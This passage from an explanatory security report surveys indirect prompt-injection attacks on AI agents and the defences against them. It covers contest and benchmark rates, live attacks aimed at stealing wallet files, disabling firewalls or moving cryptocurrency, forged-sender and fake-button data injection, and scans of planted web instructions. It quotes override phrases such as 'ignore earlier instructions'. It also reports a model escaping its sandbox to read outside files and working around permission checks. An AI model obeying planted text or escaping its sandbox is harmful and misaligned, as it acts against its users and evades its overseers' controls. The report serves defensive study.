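Attempts that depend on earlier ones can also favour the attacker, because people and software can learn from failed attempts. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attacked Sonnet 4.6, 0.67% of the unrefined emails worked. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 45 independent attempts would work is about 26%. With at most 45 attempts and feedback on its failures, the attacking model succeeded 96.7% of the time.

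The number $n$ counts only the attacks that reach the agent, not all the emails or web pages it reads. If an agent reads 10,000 ordinary emails in a year and one attack that works 0.5% of the time, its chance of being hijacked that year is 0.5%. But a criminal who sends that attack to 100,000 people with similar agents can expect 500 successes. Since copies of one agent tend to fail together, the actual number could be close to zero or many thousands.

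### Contest attackers and criminals

Contestants had advantages that criminals rarely have. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen text, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering. That reasoning may help somewhat, since 30% of attacks in the reruns worked on Kimi K2 with it and 35% without it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* therefore treats its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

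It would be a mistake to read them as an upper bound on what criminals can achieve.

The contest allowed one planted text and one turn, whereas a criminal can send a harmless message first and follow up later. Three weeks and \$40,000 are also small compared with what an organised group might spend on attacking a bank's agent. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a few more could have raised the rates noticeably. Most criminals are probably less skilled than the best contestants, but they can copy or buy someone else's attack.

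The selection of attacks alone can change the measured success rate ninefold. Most of the contestants' attempts against Opus 4.5 were drafts and failed ideas, and 0.5% of all their attempts succeeded. In the benchmark that The Decoder describes, 4.7% of attacks on the same model succeeded.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models tested in that contest. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026 and has also opened a public challenge to attack complete commercial agents.

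The figures that Schneier quotes suggest real progress, at least at Anthropic. Attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* identifies the test as Gray Swan's and gives a rate of 2.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The rate for Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, was 16.5%, and rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0% for the most capable to 43.9%. Anthropic published this comparison and sells the winning model, though an outside company built the test. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the same benchmark.

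Results from other tests follow a less clear pattern. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%) or the small GPT-5 Nano (8.4%). The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was also 8.4%, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an attack can disrupt the user's work even when it fails.

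*Divide and Inject* (2026) split the planted instruction into fragments that the agent had to put together. Through email, the attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases against GPT-5.1 and 37.0% against the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Through the workplace chat service Slack, the rate fell from 37.0% for GPT-5.1 to zero for Luna. The individual results are all multiples of one ninth, so each of these averages probably rests on only 27 attacks, too few to establish exact rates, though the improvement is clear.

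A larger test, *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), ran 14,560 attacks against agent software from DeepSeek. The attacker fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs, and the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%.

Much of this variation comes from how hard the attacker tries. Reflection AI tested one fixed attack message on its own model, Beam, and on ten other models with downloadable weights. The message succeeded in 3 to 4% of cases on Beam, never on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and in more than 40% of cases on Inkling 1T. Reflection AI then commissioned Gray Swan to test Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker found a successful injection in most scenarios. A model that resists a fixed message every time may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts the message to it.

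### Attacks on a working installation

Most of these tests simulate at least part of the agent's surroundings. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) instead installed OpenClaw on a rented server and gave it a web browser, a wallet with a small amount of cryptocurrency, and real Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack accounts that the researchers controlled. They could therefore check whether the agent had actually sent an email or moved money.

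Planted text could reach the agent through seven entry points: group chats on the three messaging services, email, a file on the server, a public code repository and a tutorial page on the web. The attacker had five possible goals:

- to find wallet files and email them out;
- to switch off the firewall and automatic security updates;
- to download and run a program;
- to send a summary of the private inbox to a stranger;
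- to transfer cryptocurrency.

Combining these with twelve styles of attack, such as a forged chain of approvals or an extra item at the end of an ordinary checklist, gave 169 feasible cases. The table shows the share that succeeded against each of five models. The last row excludes group chats and is calculated from the published counts.

| Entry point | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
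|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| File on the server | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chats | 154 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

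Every group-chat attack worked on every model, which suggests a fault in the software around the model. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it labelled messages from group members as the user's words, but emails and web pages as tool results. The model therefore received a stranger's request in the same form as its owner's. The attack worked even from accounts that had never paired with OpenClaw, so the pairing codes that keep strangers out of private chats gave no protection in group chats.

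The overall rates depend on how many cases the researchers included for each entry point. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats and two through a repository. An owner who used that model, kept it out of group chats and never let it install unfamiliar code would have faced one successful attack in 150 cases. With GLM-5, 28 attacks would still have succeeded despite the same precautions. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers ran each case once, included only four repository cases and relied partly on a GPT model to judge the results.

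They also tested a defence, though only with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its first layer scans text for suspicious phrases before the model reads it. The second checks each tool call against fixed rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. With both layers, no attack reached its goal, and on ordinary tasks the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls. But the researchers wrote seven of the rules specifically for this environment and these dangers. They also counted an action as stopped if it was sent to a person for review, which assumes that the person would reject it.

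A public challenge had a more reassuring result with the same software and one of the same models. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the challenge, which invited strangers to email an OpenClaw agent running on Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. Willison (2026) reports a later total of about 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people, none of which succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.05% would have given a 95% chance of at least one leak.

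Irarrázaval notes that most people sent the agent one-off messages, and that someone who exchanged twenty emails with it would be more dangerous. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails as probable prompt injections, and its memory included a note that this was probably a security exercise. He had to restart it several times. Its instructions also barred it from revealing credentials or running commands because of anything in an email. An ordinary assistant would not have a series of crude attacks in its memory, and its user may want it to act on some emails. Willison concludes that training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

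### False data instead of planted orders

In many of the attacks so far, the attacker tells the agent to do something its user didn't ask for. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that instead forge information the agent relies on while doing the user's task, such as who wrote a message or which button is which.

An email tool typically returns each message with separate fields for the sender and the body, divided by punctuation. The mail service fills in the sender field, but whoever sent the email writes the body. An attacker can write a body that imitates this layout, so that part of it looks like a second email from a colleague. An ordinary program still treats the text as one body because it applies exact rules, but a language model has no exact rules for this and may treat it as two emails, even if the imitation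 is imperfect.

The difference from a planted order can be written compactly. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data (such as the sender field), $D_U$ the untrusted data (such as the body) and $D_A$ the attacker's text, which always arrives inside $D_U$. A planted order succeeds when the model responds as if the text belonged to the instructions:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

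Agent data injection succeeds when the model responds as if the text belonged to the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

A defence that only stops an agent from treating data as instructions blocks planted instructions but can miss false data. Choi and colleagues found that, against agents with such defences, planted instructions worked at most 0.7% of the time and false data up to 50%. Without those defences, false data misled six models in 31% to 43% of attempts when it imitated a common data format, and in 33% to 100% when it imitated the elements of a web page.

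*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a similar gap when models wrote compliance documents from material that contained planted text. On Claude Sonnet 5, orders to override the task never worked and three other kinds of attack worked at most 5% of the time, but the average success rate across all five kinds was 10.7%. If that average weighted each kind equally, the fifth kind, falsified data, must have worked a little under half the time. Falsified data worked every time on the much older GPT-4o.

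Choi and colleagues also demonstrated their attacks on products people already use. In the first demonstration, a user asks a browser agent to summarise the reviews on a shopping site. One review contains a fake "read more" button with the same internal label as the site's real "buy now" button, so the agent clicks "buy now" and makes a purchase. The attacker can therefore choose a click inside the user's logged-in session, and anyone who uses such an agent on a site where strangers can post is exposed. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation first, but didn't specify which button it was about to click.

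The second demonstration targets programmers. A stranger comments on a public bug report, making part of the comment look like a reply from the project's maintainer. When a programmer asks a coding agent to apply the maintainer's fix, the agent runs the stranger's command on the programmer's computer. The attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three ask for approval before running commands by default, but the explanation they displayed attributed the command to the maintainer, so a careful user might well have approved it.

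The same three coding agents also accepted a forged record of their own work. An attacker proposes a change to a project and writes a description that imitates the result of a code check. The agent treats the check as done and merges the change without reading the code. This can then harm everyone who installs the software, including people who have never used an agent.

These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not that anyone has lost money to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the researchers' reports, but this does not mean that they have fixed the flaws. Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when the paper appeared.

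At least some of the flaws look easier to fix than the forged approvals discussed earlier, where the agent lacked the information it needed. Here the surrounding software has a record of who wrote each comment and which label belongs to which button. The difficulty is passing this information to the model in a form that a stranger can't imitate. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the shopping attack because it gives each button a random label, which the author of a review can't guess in advance.

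## Tests of defences against hijacking

The random button labels in ChatGPT Atlas stop the shopping attack even if the model doesn't detect it. Most defences, however, depend on detecting the attack. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to catch what the models miss. Other designs limit what the model can do when an attacker fools it.

### Training and screening

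Developers train a model to resist hijacking by planting instructions in the material it works on and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following them. They add new attacks to the next round of training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), OpenAI released a retrained browser agent for Atlas after finding a new class of attacks in its own tests. In one attack that OpenAI published, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss.

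Training requires no effort from the user and doesn't slow the agent down, but it only makes the model less likely to follow planted text, so developers add screening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, describes two kinds. Filters that Anthropic calls probes check what a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, before the model acts on it. A separate classifier checks the model's planned actions and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode combines the two.

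In the inbox example, the probes could flag the stranger's email when the agent opens it. If they miss it, the classifier could still block the agent from forwarding the password-reset messages. Anthropic points out that an attack would have to defeat both layers. But an email that convincingly forges the user's permission might defeat both, because it could look harmless to the probes and make the forwarding look authorised to the classifier.

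In September 2026 Anthropic published success rates with and without this screening. In the tests on coding and operating a screen, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, each scenario contained an attack by a professional tester, and Anthropic ran each scenario ten times. "Screening" means the probes alone in every row except the last, where it means auto mode.

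| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no screening | Successful attempts, screening | Scenarios broken, no screening | Scenarios broken, screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

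Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes blocked more than three quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded, but they blocked all of them in only two scenarios. They would therefore help a lot against a criminal who sends one email to many people, but very little against someone who can keep trying on the same agent. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

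It is encouraging that no attacks succeeded in the browser test, but the testers developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to get past auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions similarly about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

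Results depend heavily on the attacker, most clearly in tests of another Anthropic model, Opus 5. On the same 40 coding scenarios, without screening, the older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. The stronger attacker had trained for longer, on more varied attacks. Both attackers had practised on the scenarios used in the test, which few criminals could do, so Anthropic treats the higher rate as a stress test rather than a forecast.

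Fable 5.1 has a filter that stops people from using it to carry out cyberattacks, and when this filter triggers, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. This implies that roughly nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 worked, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. The comparison may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the filter did not divert requests at random and may have removed the most dangerous ones. Still, someone who picks a model for its resistance to hijacking may get an older and weaker one for some tasks.

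The system card's tables don't show how much harmless work the screening interrupts. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Anthropic's action classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or one in 250, and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. False alarms at that rate are a minor inconvenience for most users, but an agent running unattended overnight might stop at the first one.

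### Comparing companies and years

Companies use different tests, so their published attack success rates are not directly comparable. The best available comparison is Gray Swan's benchmark, which grew out of its public contests. In Anthropic's September results, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for the most resistant model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% when it operated a screen and 0.0% when it worked through tools such as email.

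Anthropic published this comparison, and some details favour its own models while others favour its rivals'. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, whereas rivals' public services may have included some. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks work best against those models. The test also changes over time. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, but the rate was 4.8% in September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added.

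This comparison doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which came out after it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against direct prompt injection and a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as the stranger's email does.

The trend since 2025 is clearer, with reported attack success rates falling. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* reported that attacks on the company's first browser agent succeeded 62% of the time without safeguards and 23% with them, over 31 scenarios. When Anthropic began a trial of its Chrome extension that August, attacks worked 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, with Opus 4.5 and new safeguards, the rate was about 1% against an attacker that Anthropic describes as trying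 and combining techniques already known to work.

Progress has been uneven across kinds of work. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only 2 of 14 scenarios when it operated a screen, but the new attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario.

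Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, according to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Cheaper models are improving too, including Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). This matters because many products use a cheap model to read large amounts of text.

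### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers have often tested a defence on a fixed list of attacks and published an attack success rate near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, showed how misleading such results can be. It retested twelve published defences against attackers that could adapt to each one.

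The twelve defences covered the main approaches of the time. Some repeated the user's request after the untrusted text or put special markers around that text. Others retrained the model, filtered its input or planted a secret check that an attack would disturb. The automated attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, measured how close each came to success, and modified the best ones. Original tests of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. More than 500 people also competed for \$20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every defence they faced.

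Like the Gray Swan contestants, these attackers had advantages that most criminals lack. Their success still means that results from a fixed list of attacks are weak evidence of how well a defence works.

Two later defences have done better. The training method in *SecPO*, discussed earlier, held three adaptive attacks to success rates of at most 13.3%, and Anthropic's probes held the stronger coding attacker to 12.80% of attempts. Both rates are far below 90%, but still far above the failure rate engineers would accept in a password check or a parameterised query. It is unclear how much worse either defence would perform against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

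### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that doesn't need the model to recognise an attack. It splits the work between two language models and uses ordinary code to control what they may do. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023.

In the inbox example, the user asks for a summary of the unread emails. The planning model receives this request and a list of available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

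```python
emails = get_unread_emails()
for email in emails:
    summary = ask_reader("Summarise this email", email)
    show_user(summary)
```

A second model, the reader, then receives each email and returns text. It has no tools, so it can't forward or delete anything even if the stranger's paragraph fools it. The planner never reads that paragraph, so the paragraph can't add steps to the program. No email is sent because the program has no step that sends one.

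Separating the two models is not enough when the user's request itself involves sending something. Suppose the user asks the agent to send an invoice to the accountant whose address is in Ben's latest email, but a fraudster has sent an email that appears to come from Ben. The program's steps are correct, but the model that reads the email fills in the fraudster's address.

CaMeL deals with this by attaching labels to every piece of data, which record where it came from and who may read it. In simplified form, let $R(x)$ be the set of people allowed to read $x$. When the program combines $x$ and $y$ into a new piece of text $z$, only people who could read both may read the result:

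$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

Before the program sends $z$ to a recipient $r$, ordinary code checks whether $r$ is in $R(z)$, the set of people allowed to read $z$. The fraudster is not in the set for the invoice, so the code blocks the email or asks the user. The real accountant may not be in the set either, and then the user has to approve a legitimate request.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. It also used nearly three times as many tokens in a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. A drop of seven percentage points seems acceptable for many office jobs, although an average can obscure tasks that the protected agent can no longer do at all.

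If the code that runs the program is correct and the rules about who may read what are right, planted text cannot add an action to the plan or send data to someone the rules exclude. This guarantee also holds against more inventive attackers, because the code doesn't rely on a model to judge whether an email looks suspicious.

Several kinds of harm remain possible with CaMeL. The stranger's paragraph can still distort the summary. The planner can misunderstand the user and write a program that deletes the wrong folder. Someone has to write the rules, and loose rules permit leaks. An attacker may also learn something indirectly, for instance from whether the program makes a particular web request. CaMeL should handle some forms of agent data injection well. For example, a fake second email inside a stranger's message would still carry the stranger's label if the mail tool labels each message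 separately.

The design also works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the planner can't write the program in advance, because the steps are in the email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agents often need to change their instructions along the way to work.

### Successors and early deployment

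CaMeL is hard to apply to agents that operate a screen. A rule can refer to a tool called "send email" because its meaning is obvious, but a click at a certain point on the screen could send an email, make a purchase or close a window. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* explains that rules about clicks and keystrokes break easily, while rules about intentions are hard to enforce when the software can observe only the clicks.

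Foerster and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the approach in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their planner writes a complete plan before it sees the screen, with branches for the situations it expects, such as a login page or an error message. Planted text can't add a branch, but an attacker who controls the page can imitate an expected situation and push the agent down a branch meant for something else. The researchers therefore had to add further checks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That is a much larger loss than in AgentDojo, and few people would accept it in a general-purpose assistant.

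Parts of the idea have reached ordinary users. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), Google describes a second model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the raw web page, so instructions in the page can't reach it directly. Google credits CaMeL and Willison's proposal for the design. Chrome also limits which websites the agent may read from and act on during a task. This design is weaker than CaMeL, because the checker is a language model that can make mistakes, and because the main agent still reads the page and chooses actions. However, the agent can work on websites that nobody has written rules for.

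### Limiting the damage

In March 2026 OpenAI advised designing systems so that a successful manipulation has limited impact, according to a summary by the security company Penligent. In the earlier formula for added risk, training and screening reduce the probability of a loss, $p_a$. Limits on access and spending reduce the size of the loss, $L_a$, and they work even if the probability is unknown.

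Scoped credentials are the most direct way to apply least privilege. If the inbox assistant has a read-only token, the mail service blocks any attempt to forward or delete messages. The agent can still read the password-reset messages, however, and with web access it may be able to leak a reset link. A token that expires after an hour also limits the damage if someone steals it.

Coding agents need to run programs, so a narrow token isn't enough. Developers can put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine that blocks access to the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox has to restrict both files and network access, because an agent that can reach the network could send out any keys it can read, and one that can change system files could find a way to regain network access.

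Sandboxes fail too, sometimes because of a simple setup mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a supposedly offline environment was connected to the internet in four cybersecurity tests. An outside tester observed Fable 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs from Anthropic's internal use, the same model worked around broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 tries to escape less often in controlled tests. A separate computer that holds no private data is still safer for risky work, because an agent that escapes its sandbox there has little to find.

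A spending cap works on the same principle. If an agent can pay only with a prepaid card that holds \$50, a hijacker can spend at most \$50 through the agent. The user should also set a cap with the language model provider, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill even without an attacker.

Some vendors put limits into the agent's instructions. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese-language article about a leaked set of instructions for Fable 5.2, describes a default block on the command that deletes files. The agent also refuses to trade shares, transfer money or enter real passwords, even if the user agrees, so forging the user's permission wouldn't help an attacker. But a rule that exists only as text in the instructions depends on the model following it, unlike a card limit enforced by the bank.

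Being able to undo actions helps with the agent's own mistakes as well as with attacks. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages for 30 days, and programmers can return to an earlier version of their code. The agent should not have access to the backups, because the same error could then destroy both copies. A leaked document or a cryptocurrency payment can't be taken back, so these actions need safeguards in advance. Models may also become more careful about such actions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse.

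### Do people read approval requests?

Many of these systems hand difficult cases to a person, so they depend on that person paying attention. CaMeL prompts the user when a rule forbids an action. *LivePI* counted an attack as stopped when its defence referred the case to a person. Meta's Rule of Two calls for human supervision when an agent needs all three risky properties.

The evidence on user approval as a defence is discouraging. In *Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of the agent's requests. Most requests are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The study of 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence of carelessness, because the command in it was clearly dangerous and only 13.6% refused it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also by Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in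 about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, so they had not simply stopped supervising it.

People also overlooked or misunderstood permission requests in older software. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed a phone app. Only 3% of those surveyed could correctly answer all the questions about what the permissions meant.

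A rough calculation shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose that 12.80% of attacks get past screening, as in the test with the stronger coding attacker, and that each one then triggers an approval request. If the user refuses 13.6% of the dangerous requests, the success rate falls to

$$12.80\% \times (1 - 0.136) \approx 11.1\%$$

If the reviewer refuses 89%, Anthropic's estimate for its automatic check in that study, the rate falls to about 1.4%. These figures come from different tests, so combining them may be inaccurate, but they suggest that approval by a tired user adds very little protection.

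People heed some warnings, and the design makes a large difference. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users ignored about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users ignored 33%. In both browsers, users ignored fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. People seem more likely to heed a rare warning about something serious than a frequent one about a technicality, though the browsers also differed in other ways.

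This is a reason for agents to ask for approval less often. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of approval requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about harmless actions. The remaining requests also have to contain the facts the user needs to make a decision. In the attacks by Choi and colleagues, the coding agents told the programmer that a stranger's command came from the project's maintainer. If ordinary code, rather than the agent, fills in the recipient, the amount or the author, the user at least has accurate information to check.

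### What users can switch on and what others must build

An individual can set up most of the useful protections for an inbox assistant in a few minutes. They can connect the account with read-only access if the product offers it, turn off web access, and leave approval on for sending and payments but not for harmless steps. They can also give the agent its own mailbox and a card with a low limit. None of these measures requires the user to judge whether a particular email is an attack.

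Individuals can't retrain the model, inspect the probes or add CaMeL to a finished product. They can only choose a vendor that has done this work, and to choose well they need vendors to publish test results against adaptive attackers. Some products offer only full access to a mailbox, so users can apply least privilege only by keeping their main account disconnected.

A company's security team has more options than an individual. It can issue short-lived tokens for each task, run agents on isolated machines, allow connections only to approved addresses and keep logs that the agent cannot alter. It can also write the rules that a system like CaMeL needs about who may receive which data, while a household is unlikely to maintain them. A five-person firm without security staff has about the same options as an individual, even though its mailbox may hold the records of thousands of customers.

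## How often attacks and failures occur

Attack tests don't measure how often attacks occur in practice or how often agents fail without being attacked. Since late 2025, several groups have tried to count instructions planted on web pages, malicious skills, stolen prompts and companies that report problems. These counts measure different things, and none measures losses per user.

### Planted instructions on the web

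The public web is the easiest place to look for attacks, because anyone can download a copy of much of it. Common Crawl, a free archive, publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google searched several of these snapshots for text aimed at AI systems. It first used software to find pages with typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the phrase matches were harmless, many of them in research papers and articles about prompt injection.

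Most of the real cases were harmless too. Some were pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one that told AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Other site owners told assistants how to summarise their pages, or to recommend their business over its rivals. Some tried to keep agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained prompts meant to steal data, and others contained prompts meant to delete the files on a user's computer. Google judged these attempts crude and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or pranks. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

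Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be small in absolute terms, for example from 25 pages to 33.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted planted instructions in about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the 27,860 matches, some in groups and some one by one. Fewer than half of the matches (12,075) were genuine planted instructions. These appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

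To learn more about the instructions people plant, the researchers added 3,312 cases from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. The table covers the combined 15,387 cases. Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions | Hosts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
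| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do another task |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden secrets |

Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft targeted only the developer's standing instructions, and four targeted other secrets. The first row includes 157 attempts to make an agent run a harmful command, such as one that deletes a database. Attacks like the email attack that forwards password-reset messages were therefore extremely rare on the pages the researchers could examine.

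Site operators placed 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data on their own sites. Many apparently wanted to keep automated scrapers away from their content, and the main harm to an ordinary user whose agent visits such a site would be a bad summary. Comments and other posts by visitors accounted for only 1.8% of the instructions. That small share is reassuring about attacks like the fake shopping review that Choi and colleagues demonstrated, which depend on a stranger posting on a site the user trusts.

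A person looking at these pages would rarely notice anything. About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers don't display, such as code comments or the headers a server sends with a page. Others used tiny letters, pale text or text underneath another element. Some of the pale text may be poor design, because Khodayari and colleagues counted any contrast below 4.5 to 1, the minimum in common accessibility guidelines. Inspecting a website by eye before sending an agent there is therefore a weak safeguard.

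The instructions also tended to stay in place. Of the archived copies that the Internet Archive had from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted text. A monthly snapshot could easily miss a criminal campaign that lasts a few days, so the scan probably overrepresents long-lived instructions, which are mostly harmless.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the instructions by giving each page to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary. When the models received the page as plain text, they followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs. The rate fell to 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which shows how the instruction was hidden, though about a fifth of those runs failed because long pages exceeded some models' input limits. Small models followed the instructions most often, in 8.0% of plain-text runs. Commercial models such as OpenAI's followed them in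 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These numbers allow a rough estimate for one narrow situation. Suppose an agent opens 100 pages a day, or 36,500 a year, picked at random from the snapshot. The expected number of pages with planted instructions is

$$36{,}500 \times \frac{9{,}676}{1.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.29$$

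per year, or one page about every three and a half years. If the agent follows 3.9% of them, it obeys a planted instruction about once in 87 years, and then it will most likely print random numbers. At most ten pages in the snapshot tried to steal data, so it would meet one of those about once in 3,300 years.

The estimate assumes random browsing. It is too high for people who mostly visit well-known sites, because the 10,000 most popular sites had fewer planted instructions than the rest. But criminals can work to get their pages in front of agents, and the estimate could be far too low for the people they target.

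### What the scans miss

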